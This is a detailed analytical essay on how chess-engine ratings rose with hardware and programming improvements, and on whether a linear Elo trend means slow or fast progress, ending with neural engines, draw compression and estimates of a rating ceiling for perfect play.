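yearly rise = (gain per doubling on the current engine's curve × doublings per year) + yearly shift to better curves

If computer speed doubles every two years, an engine that gains 100 rating points per doubling rises by 50 points a year without any improvement in programming. When the gain falls to 60 points per doubling, faster hardware adds 30 points a year, and programmers must add the other 20 to maintain the same rise. At 30 points per doubling, hardware adds 15 points a year and programmers must add 35.

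This changes how to interpret the steady gain of 70 points per doubling that Swedish testers found in both 1985 and the mid-1990s. They tested different engines at the two dates, each close to the speeds its programmers had designed it for. A program from 1985 might have gained much less from the doublings of the 1990s. Doublings kept their value partly because programmers kept finding ways to use the extra speed.

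### What the regression measures

Thompson and colleagues approached the question with statistics. They had both a rating and a speed for 31 programs from the period 1957 to 2019, and fitted a straight line:

rating = 1078 + 242 × log10(positions per second)

Each tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a gain of 242 rating points, and each doubling with a gain of 73. Computing power grew by 38% a year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying 242 by 0.14 gives about 34 points a year, or 90% of the average annual gain of 37.6.

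The fit has an R² of 0.88, so differences in speed account for 88% of the variation in ratings. Thompson and colleagues attribute the other 12% to factors such as algorithmic improvement independent of computing power. This appears to directly contradict Hippke's figure of 30 to 50%, though the same paper cites his finding that a modern program could have matched Kasparov on a 486.

But R² measures only how closely the points follow a line, not why the ratings rose. Suppose speed doubles every two years, each doubling adds 30 points, and better programs add another 30 in the same period. If both gains are steady, every program lies exactly on a line that rises by 60 points per doubling. R² is then 1, and speed appears to explain all the progress even though it caused only half.

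More generally, let b be the gain per doubling for an unchanged program, s the points per year from better programs, and g the number of doublings per year. If all three are constant, the regression finds

fitted gain per doubling = b + s/g

In the chess data, the fitted gain is 73 and g is 0.465. If b is 73, better programs add nothing. If b is 60, they add 6 points a year, and if b is 40, they add 15. All these combinations give the same fitted line, so the regression does not determine b.

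Statisticians call this problem multicollinearity. According to *Estimating Idea Production*, if two causes have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations for telling them apart shrinks from n to n × (1 − ρ²). Nobody has a measure of program quality for every year since 1957, but the calendar year can stand in for it if quality rose steadily. Computing power in the chess data follows the calendar year with an R² of 0.88, which matches the earlier figure by coincidence. On that assumption, the 31 programs provide about as much information as 3.7 programs (31 × 0.12) would if speed and quality had varied independently.

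Deep Blue is a useful exception because its special circuits made it much faster than other machines of its time. At its speed of 200 million positions per second, the fitted line gives a rating of 3087, but estimates of its actual strength range from 2700 to 2850, about 240 to 390 points lower. Such a shortfall would be expected if part of the line's slope comes from later improvements in programming, which Deep Blue did not have. However, individual programs typically miss the line by 180 points, so a single machine is weak evidence.

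In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues compared changes in rating with changes in computing power, instead of comparing their levels, to guard against a spurious link between two rising trends. For chess, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of only 93 points, with a standard error of 55 and an R² of 0.03. At that rate, faster hardware would account for 13 points a year, or about a third of the total gain. The resemblance to Hippke's experiment is probably luck, since the 95% range runs from slightly below zero to about 203 points per tenfold increase. As they point out, the test also captures only the immediate effect of faster hardware, which programmers may need years to exploit.

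The evidence that speed causes strength comes from experiments in which engineers give a system more computing power and see it do better. The matches with Belle, Fritz and Houdini clearly show this effect. Such experiments also provide values for b, the number of rating points gained per doubling of speed. The five programs that Swedish testers ran on two Pentiums gained 69 points per doubling, and Stockfish 3 gained 63. At 0.465 doublings a year, faster hardware would add 29 to 32 points a year. That is 78 to 85% of the annual gain of 37.6 points, or around 60% if the true gain was nearer the Swedish list's 50.

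So hardware may well have supplied most of the points over the whole period, as the regression suggests, provided that every generation of engines gained about as much from a doubling as these did. Those gains include the programmers' work of adapting engines to faster machines. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they count "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it" as part of computing power's contribution. Christiano would count those changes separately.

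Hardware's share of the gain also depends on the period. Between 2013 and 2021, Stockfish gained about 47 points a year on the CCRL scale from programming and 24 from hardware. Programming contributed much more than the long-run average allows, and the processors in Hippke's comparison doubled in speed only once every 2.7 years. Hardware's share was about a third in those eight years, but it could still have been well above half over the previous five decades.

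### The question behind each figure

| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the rise up to 2013 remains for hardware after a rough subtraction? | about half | Grace |
| How much less computing power would a modern program have needed to win in 1995? | 50 times less | Christiano |
| How much more computing power does a 2013 engine need to match one from 2021? | 32 times more | Hippke |
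| How much does one unchanged engine gain from a doubling? | from 303 points down to 78, depending on its speed | Laskos |
| How closely did ratings follow speed from 1957 to 2019? | R² of 0.88 | Thompson and colleagues |
| How many points went with each doubling, whatever their cause? | 73 | Thompson and colleagues |

None of these figures gives the rating that programs would have reached if computers had stopped getting faster in, say, 1990. Programmers would have kept improving their engines for slow machines, and the match on old hardware leaves out those improvements. But they would have found it harder to test their changes. Stockfish's developers judge a change by playing thousands of fast games, and on 1990 processors each game would have taken far longer or been played at a much lower level. Faster hardware therefore helped produce the better programs, and comparing finished engines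 can't separate out that contribution.

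## From 2018: whether a straight line in Elo means slow or fast progress

In January 2018, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten used the chess record to argue that even exponential growth in computing can bring only modest gains in performance. His graph, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, showed the top rating rising in an almost straight line for more than 30 years. Computing capacity had grown exponentially over the same period, and Felten believed algorithms had improved exponentially too, but the result was "merely linear improvement in the natural measure of output". He used the comparison to question the mathematician I. J. Good's prediction of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines.

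Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo already represents exponential growth in playing quality, because Elo is a logarithmic scale.

### A straight line in points is a curve in odds

The ratio between two players' expected scores, 10^(D/400), can be called the odds if a draw counts as half a win for each side. An engine that gains 50 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(50/400), or 1.33, every year. After eight years it has gained 400 points and its odds are ten times as high. The table shows an engine that starts level with an opponent who never improves.

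| Years | Rating lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 4 | 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

For the same games, the three columns show the lead growing linearly, the odds growing exponentially, and the expected score rising quickly before levelling off just below 100%.

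Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the engine Komodo, restated the objection in November 2025 in the forum thread *The future of computer chess*. He also guessed that the odds rise almost in direct proportion to computing power. If the proportion were exact, each doubling of computing power would double the odds, which equals a gain of 400 × log10(2), or about 120 Elo points. Newborn's 100 points per doubling multiply the odds by 1.78, and the 73 points in Thompson, Ge and Manso's regression multiply them by 1.52.

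Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give the general rule. If a program gains c points from every tenfold increase in computing power C, then

strength ∝ C^(c/400)

where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. Mathematicians call such a relationship a power law. The regression's 242 points per tenfold increase give an exponent of about 0.6, so a hundred times the computing power goes with about 16 times the strength. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe the chess record in this way, and one of them is Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the 2022 study.

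Experiments with other games have given exponents both above and below 1, although they varied the computing power used to train a program, not its speed during play. Neumann and Gros measured 0.55 for both Connect Four and Pentago. For the board game Hex, Jones reported in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) a gain of 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in training computing power, an exponent of 1.25. Strength in Hex therefore grew faster than computing power, even though Elo again rose linearly with the logarithm of computing power.

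### Felten's reply

Felten answered in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) by defining a second scale, ExpElo, as the exponential of the Elo rating. If the exponential is 10^(Elo/400), a player rated 2000 has an ExpElo of 100,000 and one rated 2400 has 1,000,000. A player's expected score is their ExpElo divided by the sum of both players' ExpElos. The stronger player should therefore score 1,000,000 / 1,100,000, or 90.9%, as the Elo formula predicts for a 400-point lead.

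Because the two scales always agree, game results can't show which is better. Felten pointed out that any measure of improvement can be converted in the same way. Exponentiating a measure that grows linearly produces one that grows exponentially, and taking logarithms does the reverse. He concluded that one has to ask which measure is most natural for the skill. For chess he chose Elo, because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the United States Chess Federation's skill classes are evenly spaced on it, 200 points apart.

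The even spacing of the classes is weak evidence, because Elo fitted his formula to classes that already existed. Those classes came from the ratings that Kenneth Harkness devised in 1950, according to the University at Buffalo notes. Elo explained in *1982 Badger Chess Interview with Arpad Elo* (Babcock, 1982) that once he had defined the class interval as 200 points, the system generated the other ratings automatically. The classes are just as regular on the ExpElo scale, where each begins at 3.16 times the level of the one below. Going from 2600 to 2800 counts as the same amount of improvement as going from 1000 to 1200 because chess players agreed to treat equal odds as equal steps, not because they discovered that the two improvements are equal.

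Chess players came to use Elo's scale, but a ratio scale for chess existed about three decades earlier. In the late 1920s the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for rating the players in a chess tournament that used ratios, as ExpElo does. Newman (2023), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, notes that Zermelo called his numbers *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, describes Zermelo's paper as far ahead of its time and the field as mostly dormant for the next 25 years.

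Felten had proposed another test in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first post of the series. Under this test, a quantity is growing exponentially if people naturally describe its growth as a percentage per year or a doubling time. Nobody describes Elo gains in percentages, but this gives Felten little support, because percentages would be meaningless on a scale without a true zero. Percentages do make sense for the odds, which grew by about 24% a year at the long-run average of 37.6 points a year.

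Wright (1997), in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, points out that exponentiating any scale of differences turns it into a scale of ratios, and that the distinction matters only for communicating what the numbers mean. So researchers use whichever form suits them. Neumann and Gros used strengths, to compare games with the power laws known from language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) keeps Elo and fits a straight line against the logarithm of computing power, on the grounds that Elo is "already in log-scale".

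In the comments under Felten's reply, a reader, Sami Liedes, argued that results only rank players, so any numerical measure of their skill is arbitrary. Felten called this "arguably correct for chess" but said that many other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. That is a sensible defence of measuring progress in general, but it means Felten can no longer use the chess graph as an example of slow output.

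Later users of the graph face the same difficulty. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites Thompson and colleagues' data on chess and several other tasks as "merely linear gains" from exponential computing power. He invites opponents to supply a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and writes that nobody has. For chess, the odds are such a measure, and they fit the results exactly as well as Elo does. This answer may not apply to weather prediction and protein folding, which his argument also uses.

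### Other yardsticks for the same history

Computing power has a true zero and a familiar unit, so progress can also be measured by how much of it an engine needs to reach a fixed level of play. In Hippke's experiment, Stockfish 3 from 2013 needed 32 times as much thinking time as Stockfish 13 from 2021 to play equally well. The computing power needed for that level therefore halved about every 1.6 years. This is exponential progress if the decline was steady, which a comparison of two engines can't show. The rate also depends on the level chosen. For winning the 1995 championship, Christiano's factor of 50 over about 20 years means a halving only about every three and a half years.

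Errors per move give a different curve. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, gives the figures behind his move-based ratings: the value players lose with an average move, measured in pawns and scaled down when one side is far ahead. The average falls from 0.088 pawns for players rated 2200 to 0.057 for those rated 2700. Between those levels the decline is close to a straight line:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

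If ratings rose by 50 Elo points a year, the average error would fall by about 0.003 pawns a year. That decline is linear, but each year's drop is a larger percentage of the remaining error. Starting from 2200, the error would halve after about 14 years, again after another seven, and again after another three and a half. Someone who cared about reliability and measured progress by how often the error halved would therefore see the same straight line as faster than exponential progress. This trend could not continue past a rating of 3571, where the formula gives zero error.

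The later halvings are extrapolations, since Regan fitted the line to people rated between 2200 and 2700. He estimated ratings of 2850 for Deep Blue in 1997 and 3160 for Hydra in 2005. Under this formula, those ratings correspond to average errors of 0.047 and 0.027 pawns, a drop of more than 40% in eight years. The comparison is rough because both ratings have margins of error of more than 100 points.

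Whether errors fall in a straight line also depends on how one measures them. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that the rate of blunders declines smoothly as ratings rise but flattens among stronger players. The Buffalo notes compare several measures using games from 2010 to 2019. The average scaled error followed a straight line, while the number of errors of at least a quarter of a pawn followed a curve.

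Such measures would have given Felten better evidence than the skill classes, because they are based on moves rather than results. If equal rating gains brought equal improvements in the quality of moves, there would be some reason to treat Elo as the natural scale. Regan's data partly support this. In his *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), the share of moves that match the engine's top move rises in a nearly straight line for players above 2000, but the line bends below that. FIDE's decision to compress the lower ratings in March 2024 changed which measure of skill was linear in Elo. The Buffalo notes show that the bend then disappeared, while the average error, which had been linear, became curved below 1800.

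Progress measured by rank among human players has a third shape. In a study for FIDE that Regan discusses, Jeff Sonas found that 85% of listed players were rated under 2000. An engine that started at 1000 and gained 50 points a year would take 20 years to pass them. It would need another 13 years to reach the 100th-ranked player, who is rated 2638 in the Buffalo notes, and only five more to pass Carlsen's record of 2882.

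Near the top, the engine's rank would improve roughly exponentially. According to the notes, 31 players were rated above 2700 and four above 2800, so the engine would go from about 100th to 32nd in 15 months and from 32nd to fifth in two years. The number of people ahead of it would shrink by a factor of about 2.6 to 2.8 a year. Once it was first, its rank could not improve, even if it kept getting stronger. The real record looks similar. Based on their Swedish ratings, Chess Tiger would have ranked 12th in the world in December 1999, and Rybka first in 2006.

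A drawback of rank is that it depends on the other players. More than 50 people were rated above 2700 before the pandemic, compared with 31 in the Buffalo notes. An engine whose rating stayed at 2700 would have moved up about 20 places.

### Claims that survive a change of scale

Any scale that gives stronger players higher numbers ranks the engines in the same order and gives the same date for programs passing the human champion. That date is uncertain by a few years, and switching from Elo to ExpElo does not change that uncertainty.

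A sudden bend in the line also remains after a smooth rescaling, which multiplies the slopes just before and just after a given date by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The search for a break around 1997 or 2006 would therefore have had the same result on an ExpElo graph. Whether a rise counts as a jump, however, depends on the trend it is compared with. AI Impacts compared the 303 points gained in 2008 with a linear trend in Elo, which is equivalent to comparing a 5.7-fold rise in the odds with an exponential trend. A researcher who fitted a straight line to ExpElo would find a record jump almost every time the rating rose, from choosing the wrong trend.

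If the Elo gain from each doubling of computing power changes gradually, so does the exponent relating ExpElo to computing power. Doubling Houdini 3's nodes from 2,000 a move added 303 points, which multiplies the odds by 5.7. At 2 million nodes, the gain was 79 points, which multiplies the odds by only 1.6. Between 256,000 and 512,000 nodes, the gain dropped below 120 points, the level at which doubling the computing power doubles the odds. So Houdini's returns diminish on both scales, though on ExpElo they start out better than proportional. Another scale could straighten this curve, but no scale could change how much computing power Houdini needed to reach a given level, or the advantage of a newer engine that reaches the same level with less.

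The claim that progress was slow does not hold. Even the weaker claim that strength grew more slowly than computing power depends on the scale. Measured in odds, strength grew by 24% a year and computing power by 38%. But one could just as well measure strength by the square of the odds and take the square root when predicting a result. Every prediction would stay the same, and strength would have grown by 54% a year, faster than computing power. The reason to prefer plain odds is convenience. They are easier to interpret because they are the ratio in which two players share the points.

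Whether the progress was slow or fast depends on what it was for. Fogelson and colleagues argue that choosing a measure of performance means deciding which improvements matter, and chess is one of their examples. Someone who wants to beat the world champion can now do it with a cheap smartphone as well as with the strongest engine, so further progress has no value for that purpose. But another 50 Elo points matter as much as ever to an engine programmer trying to beat last year's winner.

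## 2017 to 2026: neural networks, draws and the flattening of the line

Some of Felten's readers also objected that his graph left out AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind had announced in December 2017, a month before his post. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and trained by playing itself. It played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Within three years most leading engines used neural networks, and within five years the top rating on the Swedish list had almost stopped rising.

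### An evaluation learned in advance

Earlier programmers wrote their evaluation functions by hand. AlphaZero instead uses a neural network, a formula with a very large number of weights that a computer sets during training. Regan describes the procedure in *Truth From Zero?* (2017). For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability. During training, the program repeatedly plays games against itself using those probabilities, records which moves led to the best results, and adjusts the weights to make those moves more likely. During a game, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores high-probability moves instead of searching every move to a set depth.

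The match conditions put Stockfish at a disadvantage. It had to spend one minute on every move, even an obvious recapture, and it played without its opening book and endgame tables. Its 64 processing threads shared one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, which was far too little. Regan found it more striking that Stockfish still drew nearly three quarters of the games.

Volunteers then built Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method and runs its network on a graphics card. Stockfish's developers kept their alpha-beta search but added an NNUE, a neural network small enough to evaluate positions quickly on an ordinary processor, in version 12 in September 2020. They train Stockfish's networks on more than 100 billion positions that Lc0 has evaluated.

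Nodes per second measure only the computing power an engine uses during a game, not the computing power spent on training, which for Stockfish now includes Lc0's training. Nodes are also no longer comparable, because a large network needs far more arithmetic for each position than a hand-written formula. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 searches over 500 million positions a second, only two and a half times as many as Deep Blue. The regression by Thompson, Ge and Manso would predict a difference of 96 rating points from that increase in speed. The actual rating difference is several hundred points larger, and it comes from better search and evaluation.

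The rating gain from NNUE depends on how much time the engines have for each move. Computer Chess Index (2026) lists ratings for successive versions of Stockfish, all tested on one type of desktop processor. The table compares these ratings with those on the Swedish list of December 2023, where Stockfish runs on eight cores and has about three minutes a move.

| Test | Gain, Stockfish 11 to 12 | Gain, Stockfish 10 to 16 |
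|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds a game, plus 0.08 a move | 168 | 386 |
| 60 seconds a game, plus 0.6 a move | 105 | 285 |
| 144 seconds a game, plus 1.12 a move | 90 | 228 |
| Swedish list | 18 | 80 |

The first three rows come from the same tester and processor, so the decline there is due to thinking time. The Swedish list also has different opponents, and its gain of 18 points has a margin of error of about 43. But the order is the same in both columns, with the same improvement adding fewer points as play gets stronger.

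On the Swedish list, weaker programs gained much more from an NNUE than Stockfish did. Sandin (2022) reported in *The SSDF Rating List 2022-01-06* that an NNUE added 74 points to Arasan, previously rated 3363, and 114 to Wasp, previously rated 3264. Komodo gained just over 100 and reached 3569, nine points below the leader. Stockfish had started closer to that level and gained little.

### The last four years of the Swedish list

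| List | Leader | Rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Stockfish 10 | 3529 | 680 |
| January 2022 | Stockfish 13 | 3578 | 360 |
| May 2022 | Lc0 0.28.2 | 3591 | 280 |
| May 2023 | Lc0 0.29.0 | 3610 | 297 |
| December 2023 | Lc0 0.29.0 | 3586 | 600 |

The top rating rose by 57 points in four years, or 14 a year, after rising by 48 a year between 2006 and 2019. Only eight of the 57 points came after January 2022. The list ended after those four years, so nobody can extend the series.

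*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) announced Lc0 0.29.0 as the first program to pass 3600, but by December it had lost 24 points. The previous version entered at 3591, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022), and had fallen to 3569 by the end of 2023. Such falls are to be expected, because when a dozen engines are almost equally strong, the one in first place has usually been lucky in its early games.

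Old ratings also changed from list to list. Stockfish 10 fell from 3529 points in December 2019 to 3502 in the final list, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023). In that final list, Lc0 is 84 points ahead of Stockfish 10, or 21 points a year, which is still less than half the earlier rate. This comparison is fairer because both ratings use all the games up to the same date.

The order at the top of the final list means little, because the first ten entries are within 30 points of one another and the margins of error run from about 25 to 50 points. For example, Stockfish 14 ranks below Stockfish 13, although the newer version was 22 to 46 points stronger in all three of Computer Chess Index's tests.

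### What the old test machine explains

The association had tested its leading programs on the same eight-core Ryzen since 2017. Unchanged test hardware had also held down the top rating from 2003 to 2005, so it might explain the later slowdown too. In January 2024 a forum reader, Vincent Lejeune, asked Sandin about an upgrade and pointed out that a newer Ryzen was about four times as fast.

The SSDF's December 2019 list includes nine programs that played on both the Ryzen and its predecessor, the four-core Q6600. These programs can be used to estimate what an upgrade would have added. The Ryzen has twice as many cores and 1.5 times the clock speed, so it is at least three times as fast, or about 1.6 doublings, if a program uses all the cores well.

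| Program | Q6600 | Ryzen | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 9 | 3449 | 3486 | 37 |
| Komodo 12.3 | 3441 | 3454 | 13 |
| Stockfish 8 | 3412 | 3431 | 19 |
| Komodo 11.01 | 3343 | 3394 | 51 |
| Booot 6.3.1 | 3299 | 3354 | 55 |
| Deep Shredder 13 | 3295 | 3358 | 63 |
| Arasan 21.2 | 3235 | 3279 | 44 |
| Deep Hiarcs 14 | 3188 | 3217 | 29 |
| Wasp 3.5 | 3176 | 3230 | 54 |

The three strongest programs gained only 13 to 37 points, each with a margin of error of about 40, so none of these gains is distinguishable from zero. All nine programs together gained an average of 41 points (with a margin of about 14), or 26 points per doubling. That is less than half the gain on this list in the 1990s, when a doubling in speed added 69 points. The three strongest programs seem to have gained less than the others, but nine pairs are too few to establish that.

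Later lists give a somewhat higher figure. The December 2023 list includes five programs tested on both machines, none of them among the leaders. Their gains range from 28 to 79 points and average 54.

At 26 points per doubling, a machine four times as fast would have raised the top rating by about 52 points, or 13 a year over the four years. Adding this to the 21 points a year from the final list gives 34 points a year. The old machine accounts for about half of the slowdown from 48 points a year to 21.

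When the test machine stayed the same, rating gains came from programming rather than hardware. On the Q6600, Stockfish 9 (2018) rated 255 points above Deep Rybka 3 (2008), a gain of about 27 points a year. On the Ryzen, Stockfish 16 (2023) rated 80 points above Stockfish 10 (2018), or 17 a year. The margin of error on that last figure runs from 6 to 29 points a year, so the Swedish data alone do not prove that gains from programming shrank.

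The evidence from Computer Chess Index is stronger because its series continues into 2026 and its processor never changed, so new hardware did not affect the ratings. In its slowest games, Stockfish gained 60 points a year between version 8 in November 2016 and version 14.1 in October 2021, then 14 points a year until version 18 in January 2026.

### How draws compress ratings

When two engines draw most of their games, even a clearly superior engine cannot build up a large lead in rating. Suppose that 90% of the games end in draws and the stronger engine wins all the rest. It scores 10 points from its wins in 100 games and 45 from its draws, or 55%. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of

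400 × log10(55/45) = 35 points

In general, if a share d of the games ends in draws and the stronger side never loses, the lead is

D = 400 × log10((2 − d) / d)

No result with the same share of draws can give a larger one.

| Share of draws | Best possible score | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 72% | 64% | 100 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 95% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 99% | 50.5% | 3 |

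The second row shows AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, in which it lost no games but finished only 100 rating points ahead. AlphaZero's measured lead over the best humans was more than 1,500 points in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, but less than 700 in chess. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, also led the best humans by more than 1,500 points, and games of Go almost never end in a draw.

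Draws were not yet a serious limit in 2012. In *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012), Regan asked whether humans had drawn so many games in recent world championship matches because they were approaching perfect play. He found that engines, which were stronger still, drew less often. Only 14 of 36 games in the latest World Computer Chess Championship had ended in draws, though the field included weaker programs, and many engines of the time had a "contempt" setting that made them avoid drawish lines.

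Nine years later, Stockfish 14 and Lc0 played 40 games for the Swedish list. They drew 38, and Lc0 won the other two. Jouni Uski looked through the games and found that one loss followed a strange blunder and that Stockfish had started the other from an opening that left it about a pawn worse. In the final list, Stockfish 16 tied 20–20 with both Lc0 and Komodo. Even Stockfish 8, almost seven years older, scored 12 points in its 40 games against Stockfish 16.

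Draws become even more common when players have more time. Correspondence players are allowed to use engines and can take days over each move. According to a post in *ELO rating*, a thread on the chess site Lichess, all 126 games in the 33rd correspondence world championship were drawn. If that count is right, the results gave no information about who was strongest.

### The rating of perfect play

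Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A perfect player would then only draw with an opponent who avoided mistakes for a whole game, so its rating would have a limit. Regan argues that if an engine with rating R can draw a share d of its games against any opponent, no opponent can earn a rating above R + D against it, where D is the lead in the formula above.

In 2012 he applied this to the world champion, Viswanathan Anand, who was rated 2791. He wrote that if Anand could draw just two games in a hundred against a perfect player, that player's rating would never rise above 3500. His statistical work suggested that the true figure might be as low as 3600.

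The perfect player's estimated rating depends on how one converts a 1% score into points. Under Elo's original bell curve, a 1% score means a deficit of about 670 points, which gives the perfect player a rating of roughly 3460. Under the formula used throughout these sections, the deficit is 798 points and the rating is 3589. There are no results in this range to show which conversion is right.

Starting from engine ratings shortens the extrapolation to perfect play. In 2017 Regan supposed that Stockfish, with slightly randomized moves, could score 10% to 15% against any strategy. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online tournament, rated Stockfish at 3226, so a perfect player's rating would be at most 3527 to 3608. Regan equated a score of 10% to 15% with drawing two or three games in 20, but a draw is worth only half a point, so Stockfish would need four to six draws. With two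 or three, the limit would be about 3660 to 3740.

Peter Gerdes, commenting on the post, objected that perfect play and the highest possible rating are different things. A player who steered weaker opponents towards positions where they were likely to go wrong might win more often than one who merely never spoiled a drawn position. Regan replied that this was why he spoke of "any strategy" and added randomness to Stockfish. Without the randomness, an opponent who knew the program could prepare a line in which the program always fails. The ceiling is then a claim about the best possible opponent, as a rating limit requires, but nobody can test it against every strategy.

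Felten made a similar argument in his reply to readers on the CITP blog. He considered a player who errs on 1% of moves in 50-move games, or once every two games on average, and assumed that half the games would be free of errors. The player would draw those games against a perfect opponent, so it would score at least 25% overall and be rated at most about 200 points lower. (The chance of 50 correct moves in a row is 0.99^50, or about 60%, which reduces the maximum gap to about 147 points.) Felten adopted Regan's figure of 3600, put Stockfish at about 3400 and AlphaZero at perhaps 3500, and noted that ratings had been rising by 50 points a year. He concluded that growth seemed "likely to flatline within a few years".

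On the Swedish list he was right about the direction and nearly right about the timing. The top engine gained eight points in the two years after January 2022 and finished at 3586, just under the supposed limit of 3600. It came that close partly by luck, because ratings depend on the rating pool. In 2017 the CCRL list rated the leading engines above 3400, about 200 points higher than TCEC did, and Regan considered the TCEC scale closer to the human one. A limit of 3600 on the TCEC scale would therefore be around 3800 on the CCRL scale.

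Regan has since widened his estimate. In his University at Buffalo course notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he calls an engine "top-class" if it can score at least 25% against every possible opponent. He thinks it plausible that the best engines meet this standard at slow time controls, again with some randomness. In that case, no player can be rated more than about 200 points above Stockfish 17, which puts the limit no higher than the 3800s. He gives 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play.

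Extrapolating from human errors has not narrowed that range. Regan's 2012 line reached zero error at a rating of 3571. A straight line through games from the second half of 2024 reaches it at 3193, which engines already exceed. A line through online blitz games reaches it above 4600 on Chess.com's scale. Regan warns that the engine analysis behind these figures has a playing strength of only 3100 to 3200, so it is unreliable for assessing stronger play.

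ChessBase co-founder Frederic Friedel argues for a rating limit of about 4000 in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026). He reasons that a strong enough player can always steer the game to a draw. This supports the existence of a limit, but he offers no calculation to show that it is near 4000. On CCRL's separate list for Chess960, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order, the engine Reckless was already rated 4101 in September 2026.

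### Lopsided openings and game pairs

AlphaZero's results also show that the rating lead measured in a match depends on the starting position. White's first-move advantage was enough to turn many draws into wins. With White, AlphaZero won 25 games and drew 25, a score of 75%, which corresponds to a lead of 191 points. With Black it won three and drew 47, a score of 53%, which corresponds to a lead of 21 points.

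Engine testers exploit this by starting games from openings that leave one side in serious trouble but not clearly lost. The encyclopedia article *Elo rating* explains that beyond a certain level, differences in skill appear only in games that start from such positions. To keep the contest fair, the two engines play each opening twice, once with each colour. The two games form a game pair, which an engine wins by scoring more than one point out of two.

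A pair of games is tied if both engines win with the better side or both draw with the worse one. The stronger engine wins the pair when it wins with the better side and at least draws with the worse one. Suppose it wins 60% of its games with the better side, its opponent wins 40% of its own games with the better side, and the rest are draws. The stronger engine then scores 55% on average, which is a lead of 35 Elo points. From a balanced opening, the same two engines might draw 97 games in 100, which would limit the lead to about 10 points. An opening that is too lopsided is also useless, because the better side would always win and every pair would end 1–1.

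White's advantage differs between large test runs. In Schröder (2025), *STC Rating List November 20, 2025*, White won 29.4% of 243,600 blitz games and Black won 6.0%, which suggests that the openings strongly favoured White. In CCRL's blitz games, White won 31.7% and Black won 22.4%.

In tests of this kind, Stockfish has kept improving:

| Release | Gain over | Elo points, at most | Game pairs won for each one lost |
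|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (September 2024) | 16 | 46 | up to 4.5 |
| 17.1 (March 2025) | 17 | 20 | nearly 2 |
| 18 (January 2026) | 17 | 46 | 4 |
| 19 (2026) | 18 | 44 | more than 3 |

The gains of Stockfish 17, 18 and 19 add up to 136 points over Stockfish 16, which appeared in June 2023. That is about 43 points a year up to early September 2026, when CCRL's testers were starting on Stockfish 19. The old line appears to have continued.

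The sum is misleading because each figure is the largest gain the team measured, and each comes from a match between two versions of one engine, which can inflate the gain. Most importantly, the openings used in these matches enlarge the rating differences. In Computer Chess Index's tests, Stockfish 18 is ahead of version 17 by 31, 10 and 27 points at the three time controls, compared with 46 in the release figures. It is ahead of version 16 by 38, 20 and 44 points, compared with 92 when the release figures are added up. Adding the release figures to a Swedish rating would mix two different units with the same name.

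The near-identical gains of 46, 46 and 44 points also have a simple explanation. In Uski's forum thread *SF18 finally coming* (2026), the engine tester Stefan Pohl wrote that, as far as he understood, the team waits for a lead of 100 points in normalized Elo over the last full release. Normalized Elo divides an engine's lead by the amount of scatter in the results:

normalized Elo = 347 × (score − 0.5) / σ

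Here σ is the standard deviation of the result of a single game. For two nearly equal engines that never draw, σ is 0.5 and the formula gives almost the same number as ordinary Elo. Draws shrink both the lead and σ. In the example with 90% draws and no losses, σ is 0.15, so an ordinary lead of 35 points becomes a normalized lead of 116. The unit measures how easily a match can detect the difference between the engines, so twice the normalized lead requires a quarter of the games.

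The release figures fit Pohl's account. A lead of 46 Elo points corresponds to a score of 56.6%. If Stockfish 18 won four game pairs for each one it lost, and nearly all decided pairs ended 1½–½, it won about 35% of the pairs, lost 9% and tied the rest. That result equals about 106 points in normalized Elo. The team releases a version when it reaches a set lead, so equal gains per release do not show steady progress. The time between releases is a better guide to the pace of progress. It was 14 months from version 16 to 17, 17 months from 17 to 18, and about seven months from 18 to 19.

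### Fewer points for each doubling

The most recent CCRL figure for standard chess is from May 2026, when CCRL (2026) gave Stockfish 17.1 on eight processor cores a blitz rating of 3792, with a margin of 10 points. That is 206 points above the last leader of the Swedish list, but most of the difference probably comes from the lists' different scales, since CCRL's ratings were already high in 2017. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 19 among the engines whose tests were only beginning.

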